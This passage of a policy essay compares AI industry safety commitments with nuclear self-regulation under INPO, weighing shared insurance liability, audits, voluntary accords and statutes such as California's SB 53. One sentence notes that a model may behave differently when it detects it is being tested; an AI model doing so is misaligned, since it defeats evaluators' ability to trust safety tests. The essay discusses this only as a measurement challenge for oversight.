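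The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident anywhere might have closed the whole industry. Operators also had a financial reason to care about each other's safety, since federal law requires all of them to contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now more than $150 million. The industry's mutual insurer also takes INPO's grades into account.

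Embarrassment was not always enough to make an owner fix its plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in March 1987 for having operators who slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter and wanted its board to see it, and the two top executives soon left.

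Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the following decade. INPO contributed to this, but so did stricter federal rules introduced at the same time. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which makes staff more candid with inspectors but means the public cannot check the results.

### Does AI have an equivalent?

Both bodies had force because a member depended on something the others controlled, and lost money when another member failed. They also had something definite to check, such as the coin a bank held or a plant's shutdowns.

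AI companies depend on chips and cloud computing much as banks depended on clearing. Nvidia signed the accord, and Google rents computing power to Anthropic, but neither has promised to cut off a company that fails an audit. Doing so would lose them revenue, and antitrust law makes a joint refusal risky. Insurance is another possibility, though no law yet requires AI companies to insure against a catastrophe.

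AI companies also have smaller shared losses than nuclear utilities did. A serious accident at one AI company could bring harsh laws on all of them, so each has some stake in the others' safety. But if OpenAI had to stop work for six months, its rivals would take its customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and gained nothing when a plant three states away closed.

Congress could create a stronger common interest by copying the nuclear insurance rule. Suppose six AI companies each had to pay up to $10 billion after an accident at any of them. If each had a 2% chance of such an accident in a year, one company could expect to pay up to about $1 billion a year for the other five (5 × 0.02 × $10 billion). Halving the others' risk would save it up to $500 million a year, which could fund inspections. The companies would then have a reason, which the accord never gave them,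 to demand access to one another's tests.

Measurement would still be hard, because experts disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It would be sensible to start with things that are easy to count, such as unauthorised intrusions, the hours before staff noticed them, and faults still open after 60 days.

### Voluntary steps or a statute

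The best argument for voluntary steps is speed. Zuckerberg's idea went from a dinner to a signed text in about a week, while Congress has not yet passed a general AI law. Companies can also revise a promise as they learn. Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and a detailed statute could also become obsolete. Voluntary steps can also be more politically feasible. A president who says he will "never stifle" AI was willing to sign the accord, but might well have vetoed a law with the same four steps.

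Voluntary steps also let a willing company act without waiting for the rest. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted. They propose that AI companies first publish who can stop a model, then give an outsider that power by contract, and only then seek a law. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was blunter, telling the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down.

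That advice suits audits, which cost a company little compared with its revenue, better than it suits limits on the pace of development. The more a company must give up to keep a promise, the less likely it is to keep it when a rival refuses to make the same one.

A statute would cover companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and companies that do not exist yet. It would also remain in force after a change of chief executive or president. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm. Some companies have asked for a law themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, as *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains. A company can sincerely want such a framework and also hope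 for a single national rule milder than the strictest state law.

A legal requirement may not deter a company if the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking it. If a company would earn an extra $300 million by skipping a required test and has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $600 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns a promise like those made in Seoul into a legal duty. But its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Unless lawsuits and bad publicity add a great deal to that, the law does more to make developers disclose their safety plans than to restrain what they do.

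Legislators can make commitments binding without fixing every technical detail in law. They could require an annual audit, bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and set fines as a share of revenue, while leaving an agency to update the technical tests. They could also give the companies a year to agree on standards, with a stricter set taking effect automatically if they do not.

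The accord's January dates coincide with the start of a new Congress. A committee could ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name and contract, a list of the systems the auditor was not allowed to see, and the number of serious findings still open. Full answers would give legislators tested material for a bill. If the companies refuse, the committee can subpoena them, a power nobody has under the accord.
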